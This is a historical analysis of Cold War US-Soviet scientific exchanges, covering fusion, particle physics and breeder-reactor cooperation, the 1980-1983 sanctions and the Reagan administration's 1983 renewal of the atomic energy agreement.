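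The largest project, POLYMODE, studied how water circulates in the deep ocean. It combined a Soviet experiment with an American one, and the two countries contributed about equally. Arthur Maxwell of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution wrote that the Soviet side had good theorists and plenty of ships but only moderately good instruments. He thought the Americans were probably getting as much as they gave, and doubted that the United States would or could mount a large enough program alone. He also thought physical oceanography and marine geology had done better than other fields partly because both countries already had large programs in them.

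Maxwell also had criticisms of his Soviet colleagues, who answered letters late, missed scheduled meetings and could not keep to their ship schedules. A biologist at Duke University's marine laboratory had similar frustrations but was more troubled by the American side. His working group had no active chairman and did not meet before its first joint session in Moscow, in December 1974. One member came home unsure whether anyone would reimburse his expenses. Some of the early waste came from American disorganization, which a sanction could not fix.

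American health officials described similar focused work in a report to Congress on fiscal years 1981 and 1982, which is also in the Reagan Library folder. The largest study they described followed 1,648 heart patients, about a third of them in the Soviet Union. American surgeons performed bypass operations on one group, while Soviet doctors gave patients with comparable heart disease an intensive course of drugs. Doctors in each country also gave a reference group conventional treatment. If the two reference groups fared alike, the researchers could compare surgery with drugs across the two countries.

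In another joint project, each country ran the same experiment, exposing rats to low levels of microwave radiation over a long period. Both sides saw changes in the animals' blood and behavior, which Americans had never observed at such low exposures. Soviet scientists also had data on people exposed at work, and the United States had almost none. The National Institutes of Health was reporting on its own program, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight. But the benefits it described were specific, and Americans could not easily have obtained the human data elsewhere.

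### Where Soviet science was strong

In December 1985 George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, circulated the CIA's *A Study of Soviet Science* (1985), which compared Soviet and American science field by field. An earlier CIA draft was titled *Unclassified Version of NIE on "The Future of Soviet Science"*. An NIE, or National Intelligence Estimate, is a formal judgment by the American intelligence agencies. The researchers interviewed nearly 100 American scientists between November 1984 and May 1985, mostly about physics and other physical sciences, and then checked the answers against information from Soviet scientists and other studies.

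Like Alexander, the interviewers found Soviet science stronger in theory than in experiment. Soviet theorists were as good as Americans in most of physics, and perhaps better in turbulence and laser physics. Soviet experimenters were just as able, but they lacked instruments, spare parts and computers. One American theorist who had spent months in the Soviet Union called it "modern science in an underdeveloped country". The study rated Soviet work in each field as comparable to American work or weaker.

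The study did not estimate what ending contact would cost. But its descriptions of each field suggest where Americans had the most to lose.

| Field | Soviet work in 1985 | Likely American loss from a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Geology | Data available nowhere else | High |
| Oceanography | Huge stores of data, less impressive results | High for data, lower for ideas |
| Materials science | Respected experiments and a wealth of measurements | High |
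| Turbulence and laser physics | Comparable, perhaps better | High |
| Mathematics and most theoretical physics | Comparable | Moderate, since Americans could read some of it |
| Molecular biology | Weaker, with a few world-class specialties | Low outside those specialties |
| Surface and low-temperature physics | Held back by poor equipment | Low |
| Computing | Scarce, weak and unreliable machines | Low |

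The quality of Soviet work in a field was not always a good guide to how much Americans needed to see it in person. They could learn about a theorem almost as well from a published paper, but a visitor might be the only American to see a set of geological measurements. V. V. Belousov, the director of one Soviet institute, had suppressed research on plate tectonics, the theory that most geologists elsewhere accepted. Yet the CIA study cited geology as a field in which Soviet data were valuable because Americans could get them nowhere else.

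Even theory spread less freely than it could have. Soviet authors had to get articles past a series of committees and censors, and they edited their own work heavily before submitting it. New results often spread through seminars at Moscow institutes, usually open only to people from a few leading institutes. An American who relied on journals would therefore have learned of some work late or not at all. Soviet scientists themselves sometimes asked American colleagues for copies of Soviet papers they could not get at home.

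Hearing about Soviet work early was useful because Soviet scientists often had an idea first and Western scientists developed it. The study's examples include optical phase conjugation, a way of correcting atmospheric distortion of light, and a type of particle accelerator. Soviet researchers were also the first to notice that very short pulses of light changed the properties of certain materials. American researchers with faster instruments later showed that the materials were melting and recrystallizing. By 1985 there was a large American research effort on the effect, partly because it might help in making semiconductors.

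The academy moratorium did not follow this pattern of strengths. The first meeting the US academy canceled in 1980 was on laser beams and matter, a subject in which Americans had a great deal to learn. The academy was protesting Sakharov's exile, so it had no reason to choose meetings by their scientific value, but its choice probably made the protest more harmful to American science.

A field's average rating was a poor guide to any particular visit because, according to the study, a few very bright scientists could make the difference between an important Soviet contribution and almost none. The interviews were also biased because the researchers chose Americans who already knew Soviet science, some from visits about ten years earlier. Keyworth wrote that Americans needed this kind of knowledge before they could arrange mutually beneficial exchanges. But much of it had come from visits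 and meetings, so a long break in them would have left fewer people to interview.

### What the government's accounts showed

State Department officials were clearest about space. The 1984 paper on bilateral business in the Reagan Library folder describes the space agreement as one of the few in which "the balance of benefits was clearly in our favor" before it expired. The department put space first among its candidates for a new agreement. A companion paper on the status of the agreements lists the last joint project, in December 1983, when a Soviet satellite carried American equipment for biological experiments. The agreement had lapsed more than a year and a half earlier, so the 1982 sanction did not immediately stop work already under way.

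The paper gives no figures to support its judgment about space. But the State Department was applying the sanctions at the time and had little reason to invent a loss to the United States. The phrase "one of the few" also implies that the American advantage was less clear in most agreements. Because expiry dates determined which agreements ended, the United States gave up one of its most favorable ones while less favorable ones survived.

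Congress had asked agencies whether the information exchanged under each agreement was of equal value. The Agriculture Department's answer for 1982 shows how much this depended on the dates chosen. In August two American experts spent four weeks collecting more than 500 varieties of wild grasses and legumes that might grow in the dry pastures of the American Southwest. The trip cost about $9,300. The department reported that only the United States had benefited, but added that the trip completed a swap begun in 1978, when a Soviet team spent six weeks in the United States collecting more than 1,000 varieties of wild sunflower. Counting either year alone would have made the exchange look one-sided.

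The same month, three American officials inspected the Soviet spring grain crop at a cost of about $14,000. They wanted to know about the harvest earlier because it affected world supplies and American exports. The department also counted this trip as benefiting only the United States. The 1980 cutback had ruled out such trips in fiscal year 1981.

### Complaints about access and balance

Critics complained that Soviet officials gave American visitors worse access than Soviet visitors received in the United States. Critics also complained that the Soviet Union gained more from the exchanges, regardless of the rules on access.

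The first complaint was largely true, and defenders of the exchanges admitted it. A critic named Wylie had complained that Americans faced a language barrier, closed areas and closed laboratories, while the Soviet state could direct what its own visitors looked for. The CIA's *Scientific and Cultural Exchange* begins its reply by granting that "a very great deal" of what Wylie had written was true. *Soviet-American Cultural Ties* adds that no more than ten Americans had taught in the Soviet Union in two decades.

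Political disputes could also suddenly reduce access. *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* reports that Soviet authorities expelled two American, three British and one French exchange participants in the summer of 1960, when the Soviet Union put Francis Powers on trial after shooting down his U-2 spy plane. The Soviet academy also postponed visits by Americans in its program. Even in calmer years, an American university might have to decide whether a student should accept an unsatisfactory placement. In 1967 Byrnes went to the Soviet Union to discuss joint research and could not even meet the officials who had been writing to him.

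Access could improve while exchanges continued. Under the agreement signed in 1973, each side nominated forty graduate students and young scholars and ten alternates for the following year, and Byrnes reports that all of them received places. Byrnes thought that American negotiators had little power over the Soviet government, but that firmness and goodwill had some effect when relations were good. Americans also left some opportunities unused. More Soviet scientists sailed on American research ships than American scientists on Soviet ships. Maxwell attributed this to American scientists' lack of enthusiasm for Soviet invitations, partly because of the language barrier.

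John McTague, the acting White House science adviser, made the second complaint in testimony on 20 May 1986, when Congress was considering renewed cooperation. The testimony is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *ICCUSA (Interagency Coordination Committee for US-Soviet Affairs) (Fusion, Bilateral Exchange)*. He said that Soviet officials had made separate deals with American agencies, often against the national interest, and had acquired important knowledge of advanced manufacturing, robotics and information processing. His account is plausible because Soviet equipment in these fields was poor. But he named no project or visit, and he was arguing for his own office to have a larger role in coordinating the exchanges.

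McTague wanted a government-wide policy so that the United States could decide what it needed from cooperation and bargain for it. He did not conclude that cooperation should stop, but he said that projects chosen mainly for diplomatic reasons, with little scientific value, were unproductive and soon lost scientists' support. The Heritage Foundation proposed a bipartisan committee to evaluate every exchange program continuously, with help from émigré Soviet scientists. These critics had good arguments for choosing exchanges more carefully, but their evidence did not show that the United States would gain by ending them.

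### Who loses when the visits stop

How much a cut would hurt each side depends on how much that side could have learned in other ways. The Kaysen panel's finding that Americans taught more than they learned is therefore not enough to show that a cut would hurt Moscow more.

Suppose a Soviet visitor to the United States learns ten useful things, eight of which were also available in journals, and an American visitor to Moscow learns five, only one of which was available at home. The Americans have taught twice as much as they have learned, but if the visits stop, the Soviet side loses two things and the American side loses four.

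The real numbers are unknown, but there is evidence on both sides. Soviet scientists studied Western literature closely, including the manuals for laboratory instruments, and the Soviet academy could search unclassified Western databases by computer. According to the CIA study, Soviet visitors who had never used some advanced instruments soon became full members of experimental teams, probably because they had read so much. For them, journals could replace part of a visit. Americans had to rely on Soviet journals that censors had reviewed.

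But Soviet experimenters could not get better vacuum pumps or faster computers by reading. The study found that some Soviet institutes published markedly more after they got Western equipment. When visits stopped, Soviet scientists probably lost more than Americans did in fields that depended on such equipment, but the Americans may well have lost more in geology or oceanography, where the Soviet side had the data.

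A reviewer would need to compare similar projects with and without official exchanges to settle the matter, and few of the reviews did so. Warren Wooster, an oceanographer at the University of Washington, came close to making this comparison in his 1976 letter. Soviet scientists had joined the Deep Sea Drilling Project, which took samples from beneath the ocean floor, before the world ocean agreement took effect, and he could not see that the agreement had affected the project. He thought it had greatly helped Soviet scientists take part in POLYMODE, because it gave official standing to work they already wanted to do. Ending the agreement might therefore have seriously damaged POLYMODE but done little harm to the drilling project, although American oceanographers valued both.

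## Fusion and particle physics before, during and after the cut

Of the eleven agreements, the one on atomic energy left a much fuller record than most. It was signed in June 1973 for ten years and came up for renewal in June 1983, and the officials who wanted to keep it had to persuade doubters. Their memoranda and a statistical review by the Energy Department are in a declassified folder at the Reagan Library. They let us follow a single program from its growth in the mid-1970s through the 1980 cutback and its revival in 1982.

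The agreement covered fusion, research on the basic properties of matter (mostly particle physics), and fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. This happens only in a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at many millions of degrees. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that holds the plasma in place with magnetic fields.

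### Fusion visits from 1974 to 1982

The Energy Department counted visits in man-weeks, so two scientists staying for three weeks each make six.

| Year | Man-weeks by Americans in the Soviet Union | Man-weeks by Soviets in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 68 | 44 |
| 1975 | 129 | 127 |
| 1976 | 191 | 142 |
| 1977 | 132 | 130 |
| 1978 | 98 | 63 |
| 1979 | 33 | 51 |
| 1980 | 0 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 0 |
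| 1982 | 24 | 42 |

These figures come from the department's main review of June 1983. An appendix that its fusion office finished in March gives different numbers for two years: 83 American and 72 Soviet man-weeks for 1978, and 76 and 119 for 1979. The office marked these as estimates from incomplete files. In the main table the exchange shrank by three quarters between 1976 and 1979, but in the appendix it grew from 1978 to 1979, the last year before the invasion. The recovery also looks less complete by the appendix, with American visits in 1982 at only 32 percent of their 1979 level, compared with 73 percent by the main table.

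Whichever table is right, Washington was already cutting the program. The fusion office explained that the United States had halved the planned level of exchange by 1980 because each side now knew the other's work fairly well and Americans were learning less. The Soviet program had also lost momentum, partly because its leader, Lev Artsimovich, had died.

This reduces the loss we can blame on Afghanistan. If "half" meant half the 1977 level, the plan for 1980 and 1981 would have been about 65 man-weeks each way per year. Each side then lost about 130 man-weeks over the two empty years, while a simple comparison with 1977 would suggest 260.

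Nobody seems to have decided to stop fusion visits completely. The government's policy after the invasion still allowed exchanges that served a specific American scientific interest, and the fusion office thought its exchanges did. The office wrote that a severe cutback had become a complete halt "for various reasons" while officials clarified the policy. The two sides agreed in principle by mid-1981 to resume the visits, but no one traveled until 1982.

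Even then, each trip needed clearance from the laboratories, several offices in the Energy and State Departments, and the National Security Council. Preparing the documents for eleven Soviet exchanges in 1982 took a third of one person's working year, more than the office spent on 56 exchanges with Japan. Approvals often came at the last minute.

The American fusion program spent little on travel to the Soviet Union. Trips cost $198,000 in 1976 and $34,000 in 1982, when the program's whole budget was $451 million. The office estimated that staff time for the 1982 exchanges cost less than $300,000.

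### Why Americans lost more when fusion visits stopped

The Energy Department said that nearly all the fusion research it funded was available to Soviet scientists in the open literature, while essentially all its detailed information about the Soviet program came from the exchange.

Apart from visits, Americans had few ways to learn the details of Soviet research. The Soviet government restricted travel and was short of foreign currency, so few Soviet scientists went to international conferences, and those who did seldom explained their work fully enough for others to follow. Soviet journals were slow and left out what a reader would need to reproduce a result. Most American scientists could not read Russian, and their laboratories could translate only a few papers. They often learned during a visit which ones were worth translating. Soviet scientists hardly ever discussed failed experiments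 in public, but they would tell a foreign colleague they knew and trusted, which saved the Americans from making the same mistakes.

The United States therefore lost more when fusion visits stopped, because it was the more open country. The same can happen in other fields, but only if the closed country has something worth learning and lets visitors learn it. In fusion, the Soviet Union usually met both conditions. Soviet researchers on compact toroids, a possible route to smaller and cheaper reactors, apparently kept their equipment in a classified area that Americans could not enter, but they gave American visitors full access to their laboratory notebooks, techniques and raw data.

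The argument has weak points even here. Part of the American disadvantage came from not translating enough Russian, which a program with hundreds of millions of dollars could have fixed. The Soviet side also clearly got something from the visits that it could not get from journals. It regularly proposed more exchanges than Washington would accept, and the senior scientists it sent worked hard in the United States. The department cited this as a sign that Moscow valued the exchange, but it also suggests that Soviet scientists depended on it more than the department's comparison implies. They may have wanted know-how, or simply a trip abroad.

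### What the fusion program gained

The department's most impressive example was the tokamak, which Artsimovich's group developed from an idea of Andrei Sakharov's. According to the education network FuseNet, Soviet scientists announced in 1968 that they had reached temperatures of about 10 million degrees, ten times higher than anyone else had. Western scientists did not believe the published data until a British team went to check them in 1969. Artsimovich also traveled to the United States, and in the fusion office's words, the Soviets "to some degree, coached" the teams that built the first American tokamaks.

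American fusion researchers had concentrated on a device called the stellarator but turned to tokamaks in the late 1960s because of the Soviet results, according to GAO's *The Impact Of International Cooperation in DOE's Magnetic Confinement Fusion Program* (1984), a study by Congress's auditors. By fiscal year 1984, the United States was budgeting $97.9 million for one tokamak at Princeton.

The tokamak is good evidence that visits can reveal things journals cannot, but weak evidence for this agreement, which the American and Soviet governments signed four years after the British visit. Since the decisive visitors were British, an American boycott might do the United States less harm if its allies keep visiting and share what they find.

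The dates are better for the second example, the magnetic mirror, a straight tube with strong magnets at the ends that reflect the plasma back toward the middle. Soviet scientists helped invent it and found a way to make it stable. Americans had also thought of an improved version, the tandem mirror, and when they heard that G. I. Dimov had come up with the same idea, they hurried their own experiment and had it running within 18 months. Later, information from another Soviet group helped them design the ends of a much larger machine at Livermore, California. The fusion office called this information a key element in the decision to build the machine, and Congress's auditors list $54.8 million for it in the 1984 budget.

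Ten of the eleven exchanges in 1982 also produced specific results, according to the office. Soviet experience with controlling gas went into the design of a new mirror machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A Soviet technique for suppressing an instability in tokamaks led Princeton to reorder its plasma-heating research. The office did not estimate how much time or money any of this saved and had kept no record of joint papers.

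American scientists had not always been so enthusiastic. By 1979 most of those involved thought of the exchange as "a burden to be tolerated", and they were still skeptical when it restarted. By the end of 1982, with few exceptions, they thought the trips had been worthwhile and should continue. They may have learned what they were missing, but the two-year backlog of news may also have made the visits more useful, and the resumed exchanges were fewer and better chosen. GAO reports that early misunderstandings about what each side expected had largely ended once the two sides began, in late 1979, to agree in writing on itineraries, topics and contacts. The halt came almost immediately afterward, so 1982 was the first real chance to see whether the new procedure worked.

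### Particle physics kept going

Particle physicists worked under the same agreement and the same sanctions, but their exchange never stopped. Soviet scientists spent 238 man-weeks in the United States in 1980, 240 in 1981 and 303 in 1982. Over the same three years, American visits to the Soviet Union fell from 66 man-weeks to 39 and then 24. Soviet physicists were therefore spending more time in American laboratories, and Americans less time in Soviet ones, which people worried about technology transfer would not have wanted.

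Experiments in particle physics take years, and most of them were at American accelerators, which were better. Soviet groups submitted proposals to the American laboratories in competition with groups from other countries. If a proposal was accepted, the group often built part of the apparatus at home and shipped it over. The agreement allowed existing contracts to continue even if it expired. Such work is harder to stop than the separate visits that made up the fusion exchange.

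Equipment was the most measurable American gain in the records. Soviet institutes were supplying parts for four experiments at Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago, and the Energy Department estimated what it would have paid for them in the United States.

| Soviet contribution | Estimated American cost |
|---|---|
| Lenses and other devices for producing antiprotons | $1.5 million |
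| Large lead-glass particle detector | $4 million |
| Second lead-glass detector, of 800 pieces | $2 million |
| Radiation detector with about 10,000 wires | At least $1 million |

This adds up to the department's total of over $8.5 million. The department also expected some experiments to take place a year or two sooner. But much of this was still a forecast in March 1983. The Soviets had delivered a prototype lens and were building other parts, but the department noted that all four projects now needed major new Soviet commitments. It conceded that the American program was "not dependent on this input".

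Soviet ideas were probably worth more in the long run. Soviet physicists did the original work on a device for accelerating particles at low energies, which the Los Alamos laboratory then developed for a proposed $200 million facility. They also invented an ion source that became standard in American accelerators.

The sanctions made it harder for the Soviet side to plan. At a meeting at Stanford in February 1982, shortly after Poland declared martial law, American officials could discuss the year's program but had orders not to sign it. Activities would go ahead case by case. Soviet officials complained that they could not easily commit resources to projects that Washington might later cancel. They kept shipping equipment, so the uncertainty did the Americans little harm in this case, but a partner less interested in American accelerators might have stopped.

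### Breeder reactors, where Moscow gained more

The department judged that the breeder-reactor exchange had favored the Soviet side. This is among the more believable parts of its review, because it went against the department's own argument for renewal.

Between 1974 and 1979, Americans spent 90 man-weeks in the Soviet Union on breeder reactors, and Soviets spent 64 in the United States. Despite the extra time, the Americans brought home mostly general papers, because Soviet rules on releasing technology to foreigners limited what their hosts could give them. The Soviet visitors learned how Americans designed, built and ran reactors to high standards of quality, an area where their own program was weak. The department's reactor office could not identify any savings from the exchange or any American decision it had changed.

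Some projects petered out. Each country tested the other's fuel cladding, the metal casing around nuclear fuel, in its own reactor, but they never exchanged the final results, partly because the Americans did not press for them. A plan to test an American steam generator in a Soviet reactor ended in 1978 because making the two fit would have cost too much. The exchange came to a standstill after the invasion of Afghanistan and had not recovered by 1983, though judging by the department's own evidence, the United States lost little.

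The department still wanted the option of reviving the exchange. The Soviet Union was running two of the world's largest breeder reactors, and the exchange had greatly improved American knowledge of the Soviet program. The department said that in any future exchange, the two sides should agree on the topics of each meeting in advance so that the Americans got the information they wanted.

The United States saw a similar imbalance in its nuclear cooperation with other countries in general. According to the National Research Council's *Summary of Domestic Workshops*, specialists discussed cooperation on ordinary nuclear power at workshops in December 1983 and February 1984. They reported that information exchanges usually worked if they did not involve commercial matters, but that overall the United States thought it had given more than it got. Breeder reactors were much closer to commercial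 use than fusion was. As a subject gets closer to engineering, visitors can learn more from an open country's working methods, and a closed country has more reason to hold back.

The cutback also stopped joint work on reactor safety. The two countries had exchanged delegations in 1978 and approved the topic that April, then dropped it after the invasion. *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says the discussions restarted only after the Reagan–Gorbachev summit of 1985. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. There is no evidence that earlier talks would have prevented the explosion, but reactor safety was a subject on which each country wanted the other to do well.

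### Checking the Energy Department's account

The Energy Department was reviewing its own program, which its fusion office wanted to continue for ten more years. The review lists benefits at length but includes hardly anything about what Soviet visitors might have taken home. Two outside studies finished within about a year of the review give some indication of how reliable it is.

GAO's auditors confirmed that Americans had learned a good deal from Soviet scientists, especially in theory, and that Soviet theorists often approached problems in a completely different way. The auditors were not fully independent, because they relied heavily on interviews with the department's own officials and laboratories. But those officials told them that international cooperation in fusion was useful without being critical, and that the American program would have gone forward without it, perhaps with a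 greater risk of setbacks. The renewal papers had not emphasized this. The fusion office had told the White House that ending the exchange would "definitely be a detriment". That is compatible with what officials told GAO, but the GAO account gives a better sense of the size of the loss.

Participants in the National Research Council's workshops were similarly restrained. They listed Soviet strengths in tokamaks, tandem mirrors, superconducting magnets and methods of heating plasma, but found no compelling technical reason for cooperation, meaning a skill that the United States lacked and could get only from abroad.

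But the participants also pointed to damage that the department had left out. They thought Washington had hurt its reputation as a reliable partner by unilaterally ending joint work in space science, synthetic fuels and "even fusion itself", and that this had already made Western European governments skeptical. The summary does not identify the fusion project they had in mind, so it may not have been the Soviet exchange. If cutting that exchange did make other governments trust Washington less, the sanctions hurt the United States beyond the loss of what Americans could have learned from Moscow.

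### Who wanted to renew the agreement

The Energy Department asked for a five-year renewal. It argued that the exchange had scientific benefits and also gave insight into Soviet technologies with possible military uses, and that an official agreement made Soviet visitors easier to track. The National Science Foundation agreed. The Defense Department, where officials had argued most strongly for isolating Soviet science, made no recommendation.

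The State Department also supported renewal but wanted three years, with an option for two more. Its main reason was political, since an existing agreement let Washington do more or less under it as relations changed. The department added that visiting physicists could raise Sakharov's case with their Soviet colleagues, as his wife, Elena Bonner, had urged.

The intelligence agencies expected substantial intelligence from the exchanges but worried that Soviet visitors would learn from American equipment and measuring instruments. They recommended renewal on condition that all future work be limited to theory and data analysis. COMEX, the committee that screened Soviet visitors, took the same position.

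In a memorandum of 16 June, the White House science office accepted that Americans had learned some useful things but was less impressed than the Energy Department by their scientific value. The office had "no question" that the Soviets benefited greatly from access to sophisticated American technology. It warned that American scientists did not realize how routinely Soviet delegations included people connected with the KGB, and cited a recent briefing in which the FBI had called the loss of technology through these exchanges a serious concern. The memorandum gives no example of a damaging loss, and the Corson panel had also failed to get one from the agencies a year earlier. The FBI may have given examples in its briefing.

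John Lenczowski of the National Security Council staff had a different objection. He thought that every official agreement encouraged private exchanges, which the government could not control and which favored Moscow. He also thought renewal would look like a return to détente. He wanted the government to use visas to enforce reciprocity, and in March he had backed a proposal to do this under an existing law, the Baker Amendment, in *U.S.-Soviet Exchanges, Reciprocity, and Controlling the Hostile Intelligence Presence* (Lenczowski, 1983). But he did not try to block the renewal, and he forwarded the State Department's recommendation with a request for better controls.

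### What NSDD-75 required

Both camps appealed to the same directive, NSDD-75. State Department historians report that Richard Pipes, the National Security Council's Soviet specialist, drafted it after a review of Soviet policy in 1982. Reagan approved it on 17 January 1983. *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (White House, 1983), the text of the directive, calls for resisting Soviet expansion, putting pressure on the Soviet system from within, and negotiating on the basis of strict reciprocity.

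Under the directive's paragraph on exchanges, the United States was not to dismantle the framework any further, and was to expand exchanges that might encourage change inside the Soviet Union. It was also to insist on full reciprocity and prevent the transfer of sensitive technology. The directive's practical reason for keeping the framework was that, without one, Moscow would make separate arrangements with private American sponsors while denying Americans the same access.

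So the State Department could quote the instruction not to dismantle, and Lenczowski could quote the one on reciprocity. They disagreed about whether official agreements replaced private deals, as NSDD-75 assumed, or multiplied them, as Lenczowski thought. A count of private exchanges before and after the three agreements lapsed in 1982 would have helped settle this, but nobody in the debate offered one.

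### Limiting the topics instead of cutting

Officials could also narrow an exchange instead of ending it, as they had already done with fusion. In 1981 the United States proposed limiting the fusion exchange to theory, experimental physics and the technology needed for experiments, and the Soviet side agreed. The new limits excluded power-reactor technology, where the Americans thought they had received too little and where the risk of leaking sensitive information was greater.

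The narrower exchange seems to have worked better. Before the invasion, Soviet administrators had sometimes refused to share information, always about technology. After most of the technology topics were dropped, the fusion office reported that administrative problems fell to almost none in 1982. That report covers only one year and comes from people who wanted the exchange to continue, and Soviet officials may also have been more cooperative than usual after a two-year break. Still, restricting the topics removed much of what the Americans disliked and kept what they valued most.

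The intelligence agencies' proposal went further. It would have limited exchanges to theory and data analysis, with different effects in each field. In fusion, it would have protected joint work on theory, the greatest Soviet strength, while keeping visitors away from American machines. In particle physics, it could have ended most of the exchange, because Soviet scientists came mainly to do experiments. A strict reading of the limit would also have excluded the detectors they were building for Fermilab.

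The State Department's covering memorandum said existing procedures could deal with the risk of technology transfer, but the interagency report attached to it endorsed the limit to theory and data analysis.

### What Reagan decided and what followed

Reagan agreed to renew the ten-year agreement. His national security adviser, William Clark, conveyed the decision to Secretary of State George Shultz in a memorandum of 23 June, two days after the agreement was due to expire. The memorandum is in another folder at the Reagan Library. Reagan did not limit the exchanges to theory, but he asked an interagency group to review each one, which the State Department said was already happening. He also approved an appeal to Moscow to let Sakharov come home from Gorky, and asked for ways to ensure reciprocity in private exchanges. The skeptics therefore won acknowledgment of their concerns but very little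 new control over this program.

The two governments extended the agreement through diplomatic notes dated 5 July and 1 August 1983, published in the State Department's *Atomic energy* (1985). A month later Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. The timing probably mattered. According to *Renewal of U.S.-USSR Agreement on Cooperation in the Field of Transportation* (Matlock, 1983), a White House memorandum from June 1983, the State Department recommended extending the transportation agreement for only six months while the two sides discussed a longer extension. A short extension gave Washington the flexibility it wanted but left the agreement exposed to the next crisis, and the talks ended after the airliner was shot down.

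Washington also suspended talks on a new general exchange agreement after the shootdown, papers in the Reagan Library show. Moscow had agreed to the talks on 15 July. When officials took the idea up again in the spring of 1984, Lenczowski objected much more strongly than he had the year before. In a memorandum of 4 April, also in the Reagan Library, he argued that almost any exchange agreement with Moscow was bound to be unequal, because the Soviet government chose its participants and gave them tasks, while Americans went for knowledge or their careers. He also thought that Soviet citizens were being rewarded for obedience with the chance to travel. These are serious objections to exchanges in general, but they do not address the fusion office's evidence that scientists whom Moscow had selected were telling Americans things they could not learn elsewhere.

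Fusion visits kept growing. GAO counted 253 days of assignments by Americans in the Soviet Union in 1983 and 380 by Soviets in the United States. If those are calendar days, they come to about 36 and 54 weeks, up from 24 and 42 in 1982 but still far below the peak. By then Japan had become a much larger partner, with about seven times as many days of exchange in a comparable year. Unlike the Soviet Union, it was also contributing about $84 million to joint projects in the United States.

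The cost of fusion research eventually made the Soviet Union central to American plans again. By the time of the 1983 and 1984 workshops, Moscow had officially proposed that several countries design and build the next large tokamak together, but neither the administration nor Congress was inclined to cooperate. Porro reported in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told* that by late 1987 American officials were telling Congress that working alone was too expensive. Around the same time, according to Wilkie's *International Team Plans Fusion Test*, the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a team of 40 scientists to design the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, at a cost of $180 million over three years.

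## What the cuts cost Moscow and whether they changed its conduct

Soviet officials regularly proposed more fusion visits than Washington would accept, so they evidently valued the exchanges. Whether the cuts punished Moscow depends on how easily it could replace what it lost. They worked as leverage only if Moscow then changed its conduct in Afghanistan or Poland.

### What Soviet scientists and officials lost

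The Soviet government never openly stated what it wanted from the exchanges. Yale Richmond, an American diplomat who had helped run them, inferred seven aims from years of watching Soviet officials. His list in *Cultural Exchange and the Cold War* (Richmond, 2013) begins with access to American science and technology. Moscow also wanted to look like the equal of the United States, to satisfy its scientists' pent-up demand for foreign travel, and to earn foreign currency from touring dancers and athletes. The science cuts threatened the first three of these four aims but had little to do with income from tours.

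Soviet scientists lost the most access in applied work. The National Research Council reports that the Soviet side had pressed to move the interacademy program from basic research toward industrial problems. The government agreements on energy, agriculture and transportation already offered that kind of work, and the American cuts deeply reduced exchanges in energy and agriculture. Basic scientists lost less access. Individual interacademy visits continued, and Soviet particle physicists spent more time in American laboratories in 1982 than in 1980.

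When a meeting was canceled, Soviet scientists also lost a trip abroad, which the authorities treated as a privilege. The microbiologist David Apirion, who visited in 1980, described full members of the Soviet academy as "extremely privileged people" with very high salaries and a car with two chauffeurs, according to Doel. For them a visit to America was one more reward, and the officials who handed out such trips presumably lost some of their patronage when meetings were canceled.

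For more ordinary scientists, contact with Americans could be a strain as well as a reward. Anna Doel, writing as Amramina (2021), interviewed 23 American and 11 Russian participants for her doctoral dissertation, *A Common Language of the Earth*. She reports that some Americans remembered the joint projects with pride, as milestones in their careers. Their Soviet colleagues had to get through layers of approval, deal carefully with the security services and often struggle with English. Some came to regret professional choices they had made under that pressure. A few may have been relieved when a meeting fell through.

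Prestige was the hardest loss for Moscow to replace. Joint projects with the United States supported the Soviet claim to be the other superpower in a way that a symposium in Paris or Tokyo could not. American officials knew this, so they banned high-level meetings but still let some specialists in.

### What Moscow could get elsewhere

In a secret November estimate, the CIA (1981) judged that Western goods and technology helped the Soviet military by improving particular weapons and making the economy more efficient. But it judged that Soviet military power rested mainly on the size of the Soviet economy and the breadth of Soviet science. Western technology supplemented these, and the exchanges provided only a small part of that technology.

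Soviet leaders also turned to America's allies almost at once. On 28 January 1980 the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, largely accepted a plan for protecting Soviet interests after the invasion of Afghanistan. The foreign minister, the defense minister and the head of the KGB were among the four people who wrote it. According to the Bukovsky Archive's *Soviet Interests post Invasion* (2016), the plan called for increasing influence over France and West Germany and exploiting their disagreements with Washington about how to respond. NATO (1980) also reported that Moscow was trying to divide the allies.

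British policy left Moscow some room to do this. In February 1981 a minister told the House of Commons that the government had supported no major cultural event with the Soviet Union since the invasion. But British officials were due in Moscow the next month to renegotiate a 1959 cultural agreement so that routine exchanges could continue (Hansard, 1981). The United States had let its equivalent agreement expire.

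Soviet scientists had other places to go. Richmond estimates that tens of thousands of Soviet citizens visited Western Europe during the three decades of exchanges with the United States. Nobody seems to have counted the scientists among them year by year, so we can't tell whether their visits to Europe rose when visits to America fell. Soviet engineers still had the open literature and the intelligence services, which had brought them most of their useful Western technology. They would have found it much harder to replace practice on American instruments, or the chance to watch Americans build and run a reactor to high standards.

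### What Soviet documents record

Very little Soviet evidence shows how the leadership saw the science cuts. The former dissident Vladimir Bukovsky copied many party papers after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the Bukovsky Archive's *January to March 1980* lists those from the first months of the sanctions. They include a ten-page paper of 5 February on the decrease in cultural exchanges with the United States, which the party's Secretariat considered. They also include five papers on the Moscow Olympics, totaling 42 pages, one of which went to the Politburo. The leadership seems to have worried more about the Olympic boycott, although one man's selection from the archives is weak evidence for the comparison.

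Oleg Bogomolov, an academician at an institute that studied the economies of the socialist countries, sent the party leadership and the KGB a much bleaker assessment. In *Some Ideas About Foreign Policy Results of the 1970s (Points)*, Bogomolov (1980) counted eleven kinds of damage from the invasion and thought its advantages insignificant by comparison. He wrote that the Soviet Union had lost influence in the Muslim world, that détente was blocked and that even friendly governments were keeping their distance. His fifth point was that "economic and technological pressure" had risen sharply.

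That phrase may cover the exchanges, but Bogomolov did not name them in the published text, which has gaps. He wrote the memorandum on 20 January, before the US academy suspended its meetings. It is good evidence that a well-placed Soviet expert thought isolation was harmful, but not that he cared about symposia.

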